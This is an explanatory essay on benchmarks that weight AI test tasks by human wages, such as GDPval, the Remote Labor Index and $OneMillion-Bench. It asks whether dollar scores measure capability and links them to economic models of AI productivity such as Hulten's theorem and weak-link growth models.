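# Wage-weighted AI benchmarks and whether they measure capability

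## What it means to weight an AI test by wages

A wage-weighted AI benchmark is a test of AI systems in which human pay helps determine what the test contains or how much each part counts. Several such tests appeared in 2025 and 2026. Much of their appeal is that employers can understand a score in dollars more easily than a score on school mathematics problems. Some readers and test builders also treat the dollar score as a sign of how capable an AI system is. This requires assumptions about pay and difficulty that aren't needed to read the score as a dollar amount.

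### Benchmarks, capabilities and construct validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and treats the tasks and scoring rule as stand-ins for a phenomenon that nobody can observe directly. One of its examples is GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning using grade-school word problems, scored by exact match with the right answer.

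The phenomenon is often a capability, meaning what a system can reliably do across a whole class of tasks, including tasks not in the test. A score only records how the system did on particular questions. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers want reliable estimates of capabilities, and that benchmarks matter only as a way to get them.

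Construct validity is how well a test measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which they cannot measure directly. A careful, repeatable test can still lack construct validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed included any evidence of construct validity.

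In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure a separate capability. The study used the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and a factor analysis (a search for the few underlying quantities that could produce many scores) found no separate economic factor. A second test gave modest evidence the other way, since several factors predicted a held-out economic benchmark better than a single general index did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. But the same was true of the eight other benchmarks. We therefore learn little about what a score measures from knowing that the benchmark is economic. The study concerns the content of the tasks, though, and does not address the effect of weighting the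 results by wages.

### What the official data record

Benchmark builders who want to tie their tasks to American jobs can use two government sources. One is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, their tasks and the abilities they require. It contains over 900 occupation profiles and more than 19,000 task statements, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. Many of the ratings come from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts. O\*NET's *What's New?* reports that 912 occupations had data from these groups after the August 2026 release.

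O\*NET's importance rating, from 1 to 5, measures how much a skill matters in an occupation, while its level rating, from 0 to 7, measures how much of the skill the occupation requires. O\*NET OnLine converts both to a scale from 0 to 100. Its *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals. Lawyers need a level of 70 and paralegals 54, on a scale where arguing a case before the Supreme Court is 85.

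Level is the database's closest measure of cognitive demand, meaning how much knowledge, reasoning and judgment a task requires. But the level ratings describe an occupation's knowledge, skills, abilities and general work activities. Individual tasks have ratings only for importance, relevance and frequency. The database therefore includes how much speaking skill lawyers need, but not how hard it is to review a certain kind of contract.

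Pay data come from the second source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey. O\*NET also uses these data, and O\*NET OnLine's pay page for lawyers, *National Wages 23-1011.00*, credits the bureau. The survey samples about 1.1 million establishments and produces estimates for about 830 occupations. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note* defines a wage as straight-time gross pay, including commissions, tips, production bonuses and hazardous-duty pay but excluding overtime, other bonuses and the employer's spending on benefits. The survey leaves out the self-employed and the owners and partners of unincorporated firms, which matters for any benchmark that includes professional partnerships. To convert between hourly and annual pay, the bureau generally assumes a working year of 2,080 hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours.

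All of these figures are for occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a single median wage for about 754,500 lawyers, $76.76 an hour in May 2025. A benchmark builder who relies on it has to assign the same hourly rate to a routine letter and a difficult appeal.

### Where pay can enter a test

A task's wage weight is the influence it has on a benchmark score because of what people earn for doing it. Pay can affect a task's influence at three stages of making a test.

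Wages can enter a test first through the choice of occupations. A builder may rank occupations by their wage bill, which is the number of workers times their average pay, and take tasks only from the top. The number of workers then counts as much as pay. On the bureau's figures for May 2025, lawyers had a wage bill of about $140 billion and fast food and counter workers one of roughly $125 billion, although the average lawyer earned nearly six times as much. Physicists earned almost as much as lawyers on average, but there were only 20,430 of them, so their wage bill was about $3.5 billion. Tasks from occupations below the cutoff have a weight of zero, however the builder weights the remaining tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, used total wages in this way to choose occupations, but its headline result is a plain win rate against human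 experts.

Next, the benchmark's builder assigns each task a dollar value, called the task price. This is either what someone actually paid for the work or an estimate from working hours and hourly pay. The price can describe the task without affecting the score, and anyone comparing the cost of a human worker with the cost of running a model needs it.

Pay can also enter when the builder adds up the results. The general formula for a weighted score is

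S = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where sᵢ is the result on task i (1 for success, 0 for failure, or a fraction for partial credit) and wᵢ is the weight of that task. With equal weights, S is the ordinary average. With task prices as weights, it is a price-weighted score. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, a test made of freelance projects, report the top half of this fraction as "dollars earned", next to a success rate that counts every project once.

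Only relative weights matter, so converting every price from yuan to dollars doesn't change S. The weighted score differs from the ordinary average by the covariance of weights and results, divided by the average weight. If a system's successes are uncorrelated with price, that covariance is zero and weighting has no effect. Weighting raises the score when the system does better on expensive tasks than on cheap ones, and lowers it in the opposite case.

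### Hours and rates

Behind every task price stands an identity:

task price = hours × hourly rate

It also holds for fixed fees, since dividing the fee by the hours gives an hourly rate. An invented example with three tasks and two AI models, X and Y, shows its consequences.

| Task | Hours | Hourly rate | Task price | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a postdoc's data analysis | 10 | $30 | $300 | X |
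| B: a law partner's contract review | 2 | $300 | $600 | Y |
| C: a bookkeeping reconciliation | 4 | $25 | $100 | X |

Model X solves two tasks out of three and model Y solves one. Which of them comes out ahead depends on the weights.

| Weight | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 33% |
| Hours | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Hourly rate | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Task price | 40% | 60% |

Each model's results are the same in every row, and only the weighting changes. X leads comfortably when all tasks count equally, and overwhelmingly when they are weighted by hours, because its two tasks take up 14 of the 16 hours. When tasks are weighted by price, Y wins because of a single contract review.

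If these weights are read as difficulty, hours and hourly rates give conflicting results for the two tasks. The data analysis is five times as hard as the contract review when measured by hours, but the contract review is ten times as hard when measured by hourly rate. Multiplying hours by rate makes the contract review's price twice that of the data analysis, a ratio that matches neither measure. The hours and rate also can't be recovered from the price alone, since $600 could pay for two hours of the partner's time or twenty-four hours of the bookkeeper's.

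Each claim could be true or false without the other. A long task may be hard because any of its many steps can go wrong, but it may also be long because it repeats one easy step four hundred times. A high rate may reflect rare expertise, but it may equally reflect who the clients are or where the work takes place. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) recorded human working time and an estimated market price separately for 100 office tasks, with the prices in Chinese yuan. The tasks averaged 2.32 hours and the equivalent of $6.86, or about $3 an hour. At the US median for all occupations, $24.51 an hour, the same working time would cost about $57. If all the prices in a test come from the same market, this difference cancels out. In a test that mixed Chinese and US prices, an American hour would weigh about eight times as much as a Chinese one, even if the work were identical.

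The source of the rate can matter as much as the market. Suppose the builder of the three-task test doesn't know what the law partner earns and uses the official median for lawyers instead. Task B then costs $153.52 instead of $600, and X leads by 72% to 28%. The two models tie when the rate for B is $200 an hour. So the ranking depends on the partner's pay, which has nothing to do with either model and may not be in the wage survey, because the survey leaves out partners in unincorporated firms.

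### The two links between pay and capability

Taking Y's 60% as evidence that Y is the more capable model assumes that higher-paid tasks are harder for AI. This requires both that higher-paid work demands more knowledge, reasoning and judgment from people, and that AI systems fail more often at tasks that demand more of these from people.

Either link can fail while the other holds. The law partner may charge $300 for a review that a junior colleague could do equally well, in which case the first link fails. Or the review may be the most demanding of the three tasks for a person, but AI systems may rarely fail at that kind of close reading and fail more often at the reconciliation. The pay would then be a fair guide to human effort but a poor guide to what Y has shown it can do.

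Chains of this sort also weaken quickly when the links are only tendencies. Suppose pay correlates with cognitive demand at 0.7, and cognitive demand correlates with AI difficulty at 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. (Both numbers are made up, and high by the standards of social science.) If pay is connected to AI difficulty only through cognitive demand, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between pay and AI difficulty is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and pay accounts for about a quarter of the variation in AI difficulty. Without those assumptions, the correlation could be anything from just below zero to 1, so the only way to find out is to measure pay against AI failures directly.

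A score of economic value needs neither link. Suppose a firm pays for exactly these three tasks and wants to know what share of its labor cost falls on work that each model can do. The answers are 40% and 60%, and they are correct even if the partner's rate is due entirely to the prestige of the partner's own firm. The firm paying for the tasks has to trust the prices and the judgment that the work was acceptable, but it doesn't need to know what makes work difficult for people or machines. A score of capability needs both links, and if hours are part of the weight, it also needs some reason to think that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI.

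Researchers differ in how far they treat a task's dollar value as a measure of its difficulty. Patwardhan and colleagues had occupational experts rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, separately from its dollar value. Mazeika and colleagues cite project costs above $10,000 and completion times over 100 hours to show that their projects span "a broad range of difficulty". Completion time may be a reasonable shorthand for difficulty, but using cost this way assumes that both links hold.

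## How current benchmarks attach pay to tasks

Benchmark builders price tasks using official wage statistics, client payments or expert guesses. The source determines what a dollar in the final score can represent, and builders also differ in what they say the dollars measure.

### Occupations chosen by wage bill

GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. To choose them, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, which put general and operations managers in retail trade and customer service representatives in finance. To exclude occupations that consist mainly of physical work, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label each O\*NET task as digital or non-digital, and kept occupations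 in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total. Tasks that O\*NET rates as more relevant, important or frequent counted for more in that percentage. They then selected the five remaining occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except retail trade, which supplied four.

The benchmark compares occupations only within their sector, so the wage bill needed for inclusion varies widely. In professional, scientific and technical services, the included occupation with the smallest wage bill was project management specialists, at about $109 billion. In real estate it was concierges, at $1.8 billion. Physicists earn nearly twice as much in total as concierges, but they aren't among the 44 occupations.

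The sector rule adds another distortion, because GDP includes profits and rents as well as wages. Real estate is the largest of the nine sectors, at 13.8% of GDP, but its five chosen occupations earn only about $62 billion in total, compared with about $741 billion for the five from professional services.

After this stage, an occupation's total wages no longer matter. GDPval gives every occupation 30 tasks, or 2.3% of the full set of 1,320, although general and operations managers earn 265 times as much in total as concierges. Most occupations' shares of the tasks therefore don't match their shares of the American payroll.

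Patwardhan and colleagues priced each task by multiplying the average estimate of how long it takes by the median hourly wage for the occupation. All tasks in an occupation share one hourly rate, so ranking them by price gives the same order as ranking them by hours. Pay could therefore reveal something about difficulty only in comparisons between occupations. The median wage also isn't adjusted for experience. The experts who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that the wage figures probably understate what such people cost.

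The resulting prices range from $8.53 to $32,028.70, with a median of $147.31 and a mean of $391.44. If these prices were weights, the most expensive task would count as much as 217 tasks at the median. The experts also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.2. Under those ratings, one task could count at most five times as much as another. The five-point scale limits the spread in a way that dollars don't, and the comparison doesn't show that either measure is wrong. But using price as a proxy for difficulty would produce a very different test from using the ratings.

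GDPval's headline win rate comes from experts in the relevant occupation, who compare unlabeled work by models and people on a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The win rate does not use dollar values, which Patwardhan and colleagues use only to compare the cost of an expert working alone with that of an expert who first tries a model.

### Prices from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index builds its tasks from finished jobs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere and ended up with 240. Mazeika and colleagues set each task's price at what the freelancer had originally earned for the project or, failing that, the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for doing it again, rather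 than what the researchers paid for the sample.

These prices reflect the market more closely than a national median does, but freelancers reported them from their own records or memory. When someone gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. About 5% of the projects have no price. Most projects with a known completion date were less than five years old, and the researchers did not adjust the prices for inflation.

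The average project cost $632.60 and the median $200, because a few large projects account for a large share of the total. The most expensive project, which is 0.4% of the projects by count, cost $22,500. That is about 16% of the $143,991 that an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) could earn by completing all of them.

Mazeika and colleagues turn these projects into several scores:

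- The **automation rate** is the percentage of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.
- **Dollars earned** is the sum of the human prices of the projects that an agent completes to that standard.
- **Autoflation** is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle falls when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each project, human or AI.

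The formula for autoflation is

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest AI cost) / Σ human cost

where an AI that fails a project has an infinite cost for it, so that the human price stands.

Suppose a bundle has three projects, costing $100, $200 and $700, and the only available agent completes just the $200 project, for $5. The agent's automation rate is 33%, it earns $200, and autoflation is 1 − (100 + 5 + 700)/1,000, or 19.5%. If it completes just the $700 project for $5 instead, the automation rate stays at 33%, but dollars earned rise to $700 and autoflation to 69.5%.

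Dollars earned measures a single agent, while autoflation pools the results of all agents. Even a capable agent adds nothing to autoflation if it only repeats what others have already done at the same cost. Because an AI attempt cost $2.34 on average when Mazeika and colleagues published their first results, autoflation is very close to a price-weighted success rate for all the agents combined.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had better price data for *UpBench* because they work at Upwork and could use the company's payment records. The benchmark has 322 fixed-price jobs, each with a single milestone and a verified client payment, which serves as the task price. Yi and colleagues left out hourly jobs, and the data fields they list include start and end dates but not hours worked, so users of the benchmark can't calculate hourly rates. They also deliberately chose simple, well-defined jobs,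 which excludes most of the range over which price might track difficulty. Upwork's label for the level of expertise a job requires is a separate field.

SWE-Lancer, an earlier test of the same type, is a collection of freelance software engineering jobs that had paid real money. OpenAI, which built it, presents converting model performance into money as a way to study AI's economic impact.

### Prices from estimates

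Most tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal, the test of Chinese office work, never had a price of their own. For about 20% of them, the practitioners who proposed the task knew what similar work had cost to outsource online, and Zhou and colleagues used that figure.

For the rest, three experts each estimated a price. Zhou and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and middle estimates with the gap between the middle and lowest. If one gap was at least twice the other, they discarded the estimate farthest from the middle one and averaged the remaining two. Otherwise they averaged all three. For example, if the estimates were 40, 50 and 90 yuan, they would discard the 90 and set the price at 45 yuan.

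The experts based their estimates on the occupation, typical pay and the complexity of the task. This makes it harder to use the benchmark to test whether price follows difficulty, because a correlation could partly reflect the experts' own assumption that tasks that look complicated should be priced higher.

The working times rest on much firmer evidence. At least two junior workers did each task without AI help, and a third did it too if the slower one took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one. The recorded time is the average of the two shortest times. Zhou and colleagues report an unweighted score, a price-weighted score and a time-weighted score. They calculate both weighted scores as sums, without dividing by the total weight.

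*$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest hourly wages of these benchmarks. It has 400 tasks in finance, law, healthcare, natural science and industry. Each task's value is the time a senior professional would need, as estimated by two or three experts, multiplied by an hourly wage. The benchmark is named for the total value of its tasks, which exceeds $1 million. Half the tasks form a Chinese subset priced in yuan, and half form a global subset priced in dollars.

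For American wages, Yang and colleagues combined the official survey with industry reports on highly paid roles such as medical specialists. Where a source gave only wages, they multiplied by 1.3 to account for benefits, because benefits make up about 31% of total compensation in the US. This multiplier is too small. On the figures they cite, an average hour costs employers $33.02 in wages and $15.03 in benefits, so total compensation is 1.46 times wages. Tasks based on wage-only sources are therefore priced about 11% too low relative to tasks whose sources already included benefits.

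This error is small compared with the differences between fields. In the global subset, healthcare tasks take 22.9 hours on average and natural science tasks take 22.4, but the hourly rate is $354.90 for healthcare and $84.60 for natural science, so one healthcare task is worth as much as 4.3 natural science tasks. Each field has a fifth of the tasks, but healthcare accounts for 32% of the dollars and natural science for less than 8%.

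Healthcare has about 60% of finance's hourly rate in the Chinese subset, but twice finance's rate in the global subset. This reversal is easier to explain by how each country pays its doctors and bankers than by medicine being less demanding than finance in China and more demanding in the United States.

The overall expert score in $OneMillion-Bench does not have this problem because it weights the five fields equally. Prices do matter when Yang and colleagues describe agents by how much the agents earn.

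Dividing mean price by mean hours shows how far apart the benchmarks are on the value of an hour's work.

| Benchmark | Source of the hours | Source of the price | Mean hours | Mean price | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Timed junior workers | Similar jobs or expert estimates | 2.32 | $6.86 | $3 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' reports | Freelancers' reports | 28.9 | $632.60 | $22 |
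| GDPval | Experts' estimates | National median wage | 8.63 | $391.44 | $45 |
| $OneMillion-Bench, global subset | Senior experts' estimates | Wage data and industry reports | 25.5 | $5,042 | $198 |

The figure for the Remote Labor Index is approximate because some projects have a price but no recorded time. Some of the spread reflects real differences in seniority and occupation, and some comes from location and from the choice between wages, fees and full compensation. None of the builders intended their dollar values to be comparable with those of other benchmarks. A score of $5,000 equals roughly the value of one average task in $OneMillion-Bench, or seven times the total value of all the tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal.

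The Iceberg Index (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, applies wage weights without giving an AI system any task at all. It matches the skills that occupations use with the skills that existing AI tools can perform, and expresses the overlap as a share of wages. In outline,

index = Σ(wage bill of occupation × share of its skills that AI can perform) / Σ wage bills

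The index is structured like an ordinary price-weighted score, but it uses occupations instead of tasks and a judgment about skills instead of a test result. The overlap it measures is 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion. A mistake about a large occupation such as registered nurses, who together earn $323 billion a year, would shift the total far more than the same mistake about physicists.

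### What the tests leave out

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that GDPval covers less than 5% of the occupations in the American economy, or 44 of the 1,016 they count in O\*NET. The low coverage is partly deliberate, because a few large occupations account for a great deal of pay. Still, the benchmark doesn't measure how models do in the other 972.

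In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data for training and testing AI, published a map in which benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations, or 23%. Mercor has a commercial interest in the gaps because it sells data to fill them, but its count is in line with academic findings.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford mapped 43 agent benchmarks to occupations in 2026. According to Wan and colleagues, they found that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations have 3.5% of American jobs. This imbalance exists because programming tasks are easy to collect and grade and are familiar to the people who build benchmarks, not because of wage weights. Choosing occupations by wage bill corrects part of the imbalance, since software developers are just one of the 44 occupations in GDPval.

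Pay-based selection systematically excludes unpaid work and work that few people are paid to do, such as physics. A person who organizes a relative's medical care may do much the same reading, scheduling and arguing with insurers as a paid case manager, but only the case manager's hours can enter the calculation.

Benchmark builders can also select tasks by hourly pay instead of total pay. Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark consists of tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe these as classically high-paid white-collar jobs. They also report that the builders used language models to make the tasks harder, and that it's unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. If models do poorly on APEX-Agents, the added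 difficulty could be a reason, as could the high-paid nature of the work.

The benchmarks also exclude tasks for practical reasons. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with clients. It also excludes most legal work, because the documents contain personal information, and keeps only work that evaluators can inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham say it has a large share of video, design and other multimedia projects because the output has to be judged by eye.

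Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI systems could already do many such projects, which made them uninformative. That's sensible in a test meant to track progress, but it means the dollar figures no longer represent the freelance market. An agent that earns 10% of the available money has done 10%, by value, of the work that remained after the builders removed some of what AI does best. The adversarial filter in $OneMillion-Bench, which keeps a task only if several leading agents fail it, has a similar effect.

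EconEvals, an evaluation suite by Wan and colleagues, avoids choosing occupations by pay. It covers all 1,016 occupations by having a language model play a worker in each one and write requests that worker might send to a chatbot. Wan and colleagues estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's, but they acknowledge that the cheaper method lowers quality. GDPval's tasks come from practicing professionals and resemble finished work, whereas EconEvals mostly tests single replies and uses another language model to grade them. At present, benchmark builders must choose between broad coverage and tasks written by people who do the job, and pay is one of the few available rules for deciding which jobs get expert-written tasks.

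### Who reads price as difficulty

Patwardhan and colleagues claim that GDPval's tasks are realistic and economically valuable. They contrast the benchmark with academic tests that focus on difficult reasoning, and they don't present a task's dollar value as a sign of how hard it is. They do link difficulty to time, however, listing "long-horizon difficulty" as one of the benchmark's advantages because its tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

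Mazeika and colleagues go further, treating cost as a sign of difficulty in a figure caption. The caption appears under the heading "Difficulty and economic value", in a section that uses prices and completion times together to describe the effort behind each project. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, also lists both under "Project Difficulty & Value" on its page for the benchmark.

In the Remote Labor Index, the price of a project and the time it took have a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, so differences in hours account for about 62% of the variation in price. Expensive projects are therefore usually long ones, which gives some support for treating price as a measure of difficulty. But price is then a stand-in for length, and anyone who has the hours can use them directly. The remaining 38% of the variation comes from hourly rates and errors of memory and rounding, and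 nothing in the paper connects those to difficulty.

The SWE-Lancer paper (Miserendino et al., 2025) states the idea most clearly, describing the payments as a difficulty gradient set by the market because harder tasks typically pay more. The argument is strongest for this benchmark because all the jobs are software engineering and come from one marketplace, so differences in occupation and country affect pay much less than in GDPval or $OneMillion-Bench. A client who can't find anyone to fix a bug for $500 may have to offer $2,000. But the reason may be that the bug is urgent or tedious rather than difficult, and the payment record doesn't show which.

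Zhou and colleagues distinguish a task's price from its difficulty. They say that price reflects how important the task seems to users or how much they are willing to pay, and they interpret the price-weighted score as the market value an agent captures. They use working time to gauge difficulty, citing evidence that both people and models scored lower on tasks that took longer. The grading of each task also accounts for difficulty, with one point for meeting an easy requirement, three for a medium one and five for a hard one, regardless of the task's price.

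Yang and colleagues say that $OneMillion-Bench measures agents' capabilities through labor costs, expressing capability as an amount of reliable work and what that work is worth. On this reading, expensive tasks don't need to be harder, because being capable just means being able to do valuable work. The problem is that this definition makes capability depend on wages. If American hospitals cut specialists' pay by half, an agent that was good at healthcare tasks would become less capable without any change to its software.

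Brand and Burnham are more cautious about the tests they review. They expect progress on these tests to accompany practical usefulness, and they note that a longer task doesn't always cost more. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took 29 hours on average and cost about $600, while two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more.

People were defining AI progress by economic value before any of these benchmarks existed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify how to count "most". A system could outperform people in most occupations but not in the ones that account for most wages, or the other way round. General and operations managers alone receive about 16% of the pay in GDPval's 44 occupations, so counting by occupation and counting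 by dollars could easily give different answers about whether a system has crossed the threshold.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. It measures the speed of takeoff as the time between AI that can perform 20% of these tasks, by weight, and AI that can perform all of them. Fixing the year keeps the percentages from moving when automation changes what people earn. The model separately estimates the computing power needed to train AI for a given share of tasks, with its own uncertainty, so a task's wage weight doesn't determine how hard it is to automate.

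## The labor cost that wage weights measure

Wage weights have a sound basis in economics when the aim is to measure cost. A test of professional work may contain a contract review and a floor plan, and adding them up requires a common unit. National accountants have the same problem when they add haircuts to steel, and they solve it by multiplying each quantity by its price.

In the earlier example of a firm with three tasks, model X can do the $300 data analysis and the $100 reconciliation, and model Y can do only the $600 contract review. If either model cuts the cost of any task it can do by a quarter, X saves the firm $100 and Y saves it $150. Y is the better purchase even though it completes half as many tasks, so a firm that chose by plain success rate would buy the wrong model. The price-weighted scores, 40% for X and 60% for Y, are in the same proportion as the savings.

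### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that similar arithmetic works for a whole economy. When improvements are small,

ΔY / Y ≈ Σ cᵢ × (ΔAᵢ / Aᵢ)

where Y is total output, Aᵢ is productivity at task i, and cᵢ is the task's share of total cost. The percentage gain in output is the sum of each task's cost share times its percentage gain in productivity.

If a task accounts for 6% of all costs and becomes 10% more productive, the same amount of it can be done with roughly 10% fewer resources. That frees about 0.6% of all resources, and using them elsewhere raises output by about 0.6%. It doesn't matter much where they go, because in an efficient economy firms have already placed workers and machines so that the last dollar spent on each task adds the same value.

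Hulten's own version weights each industry by its sales divided by GDP. These weights can add up to more than 1 because industries sell to one another. For tasks that workers perform directly, the weight is the task's cost share.

Two tasks that cost the same get equal weight regardless of difficulty, because the same percentage improvement in either frees resources of equal value.

The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices match the value of the last unit of work. If pay includes a rent, or if people benefit from work without paying for it, as they often do from research, cost shares are still right for the payer's budget but may be wrong for society.

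### From affected tasks to output

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of these within the decade. That leaves 4.6%. Experiments with writers and customer service workers suggested an average saving of 27% on labor. Since labor makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, their total cost would fall by about 15%. The gain in productivity is then

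0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu also gave a lower estimate, a little over 0.5%, on the grounds that the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and that AI would save less on harder ones. Difficulty therefore enters the calculation through the estimated savings. Acemoglu doesn't infer it from what the tasks cost.

A price-weighted score can serve as the share of tasks affected, at least for the kind of work in the benchmark. In the three-task firm, multiplying Y's score of 60% by a saving of 25% gives a 15% reduction in cost, which matches the $150. Y's unweighted success rate of 33% would give only 8%.

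The size of the saving is harder to establish, because a success rate isn't a saving. A firm that tries a model first has to pay for the attempt and for someone to check it, and then has to pay a person to do the task whenever the attempt fails:

expected cost = attempt + checking + (1 − success rate) × human cost

Suppose the model succeeds at the $600 review 60% of the time, each attempt costs $5, and a check that catches every failure costs $150. The expected cost is $395, so the firm saves 34%.

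Economists who use this framework can agree on the weights and still disagree widely about the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, contrast Acemoglu's result of less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year with the 0.7 points that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel arrived at after questioning some of his empirical choices. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula with more recent studies and counts a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

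### When improvements change the shares

Hulten's formula is reliable only for small changes because improvements also alter the cost shares. Suppose the three-task firm needs one of each task for every client, and AI cuts the cost of the contract review from $600 to $60. The total cost per client falls to $460, and the review's share drops from 60% to 13%. At the new prices, Y's score falls from 60% to 13% because the work it can do now costs less, and X's rises from 40% to 87%, although neither model has changed.

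The table shows how many more clients the firm could serve on the same budget. The review's share of the cost stays at 60% throughout the middle column but can fall in the last column.

| Fall in the cost of the review | Extra clients, constant share | Extra clients, changing share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 52% | 43% |
| 90% | 298% | 117% |

The difference is trivial for a 10% improvement, but for a 90% improvement the constant share makes the gain look two and a half times as large as it is.

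Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to larger changes by taking account of how the shares move. For a single task, with changes measured in natural logarithms (ln), the first correction is the last term here:

Δ ln Y ≈ c × Δ ln A + ½ × (dc / d ln A) × (Δ ln A)²

The expression dc / d ln A is the rate at which the task's cost share changes as productivity rises. In the example, it starts at −0.24. With this correction, the formula gives 43% for the middle row, which matches the true figure, and 111% for the bottom row, which is close to that row's true figure.

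The correction can also be positive. If cheap reviews led clients to order many more of them, the review's share of costs could rise, and the constant-share estimate would be too low. Baqaee and Farhi show that the result depends on how easily one input can replace another, how producers are linked, and returns to scale, none of which are included in a table of wages.

Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously over the same period. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* attributes computing's small share of spending to its price, which has fallen close to zero. Anyone judging computers by their cost share would have concluded that they became less important after 2000.

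### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti explain the falling share with a model of "weak links", tasks that limit total output because other tasks can't easily replace them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The key number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can take the place of another. At 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions. At 1, cost shares stay constant. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based partly on estimates of how easily firms replace labor with equipment. If tasks with a cost share of c become free and unlimited, and the people and machines doing the remaining tasks stay where they are, then

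new output / old output = (1 − c)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives the same figure when c is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 35%. The gains would be larger if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. Still, AI that could do half of all work, measured by cost, might raise output by much less than half.

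Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis suggests that the range of automated tasks matters a great deal. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at their actual pace. This calculation relies on estimates of past automation from ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call "heroic". In their projections, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

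Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. A price-weighted score does little to settle this disagreement, since the task that delays all the others may account for a tiny part of the payroll.

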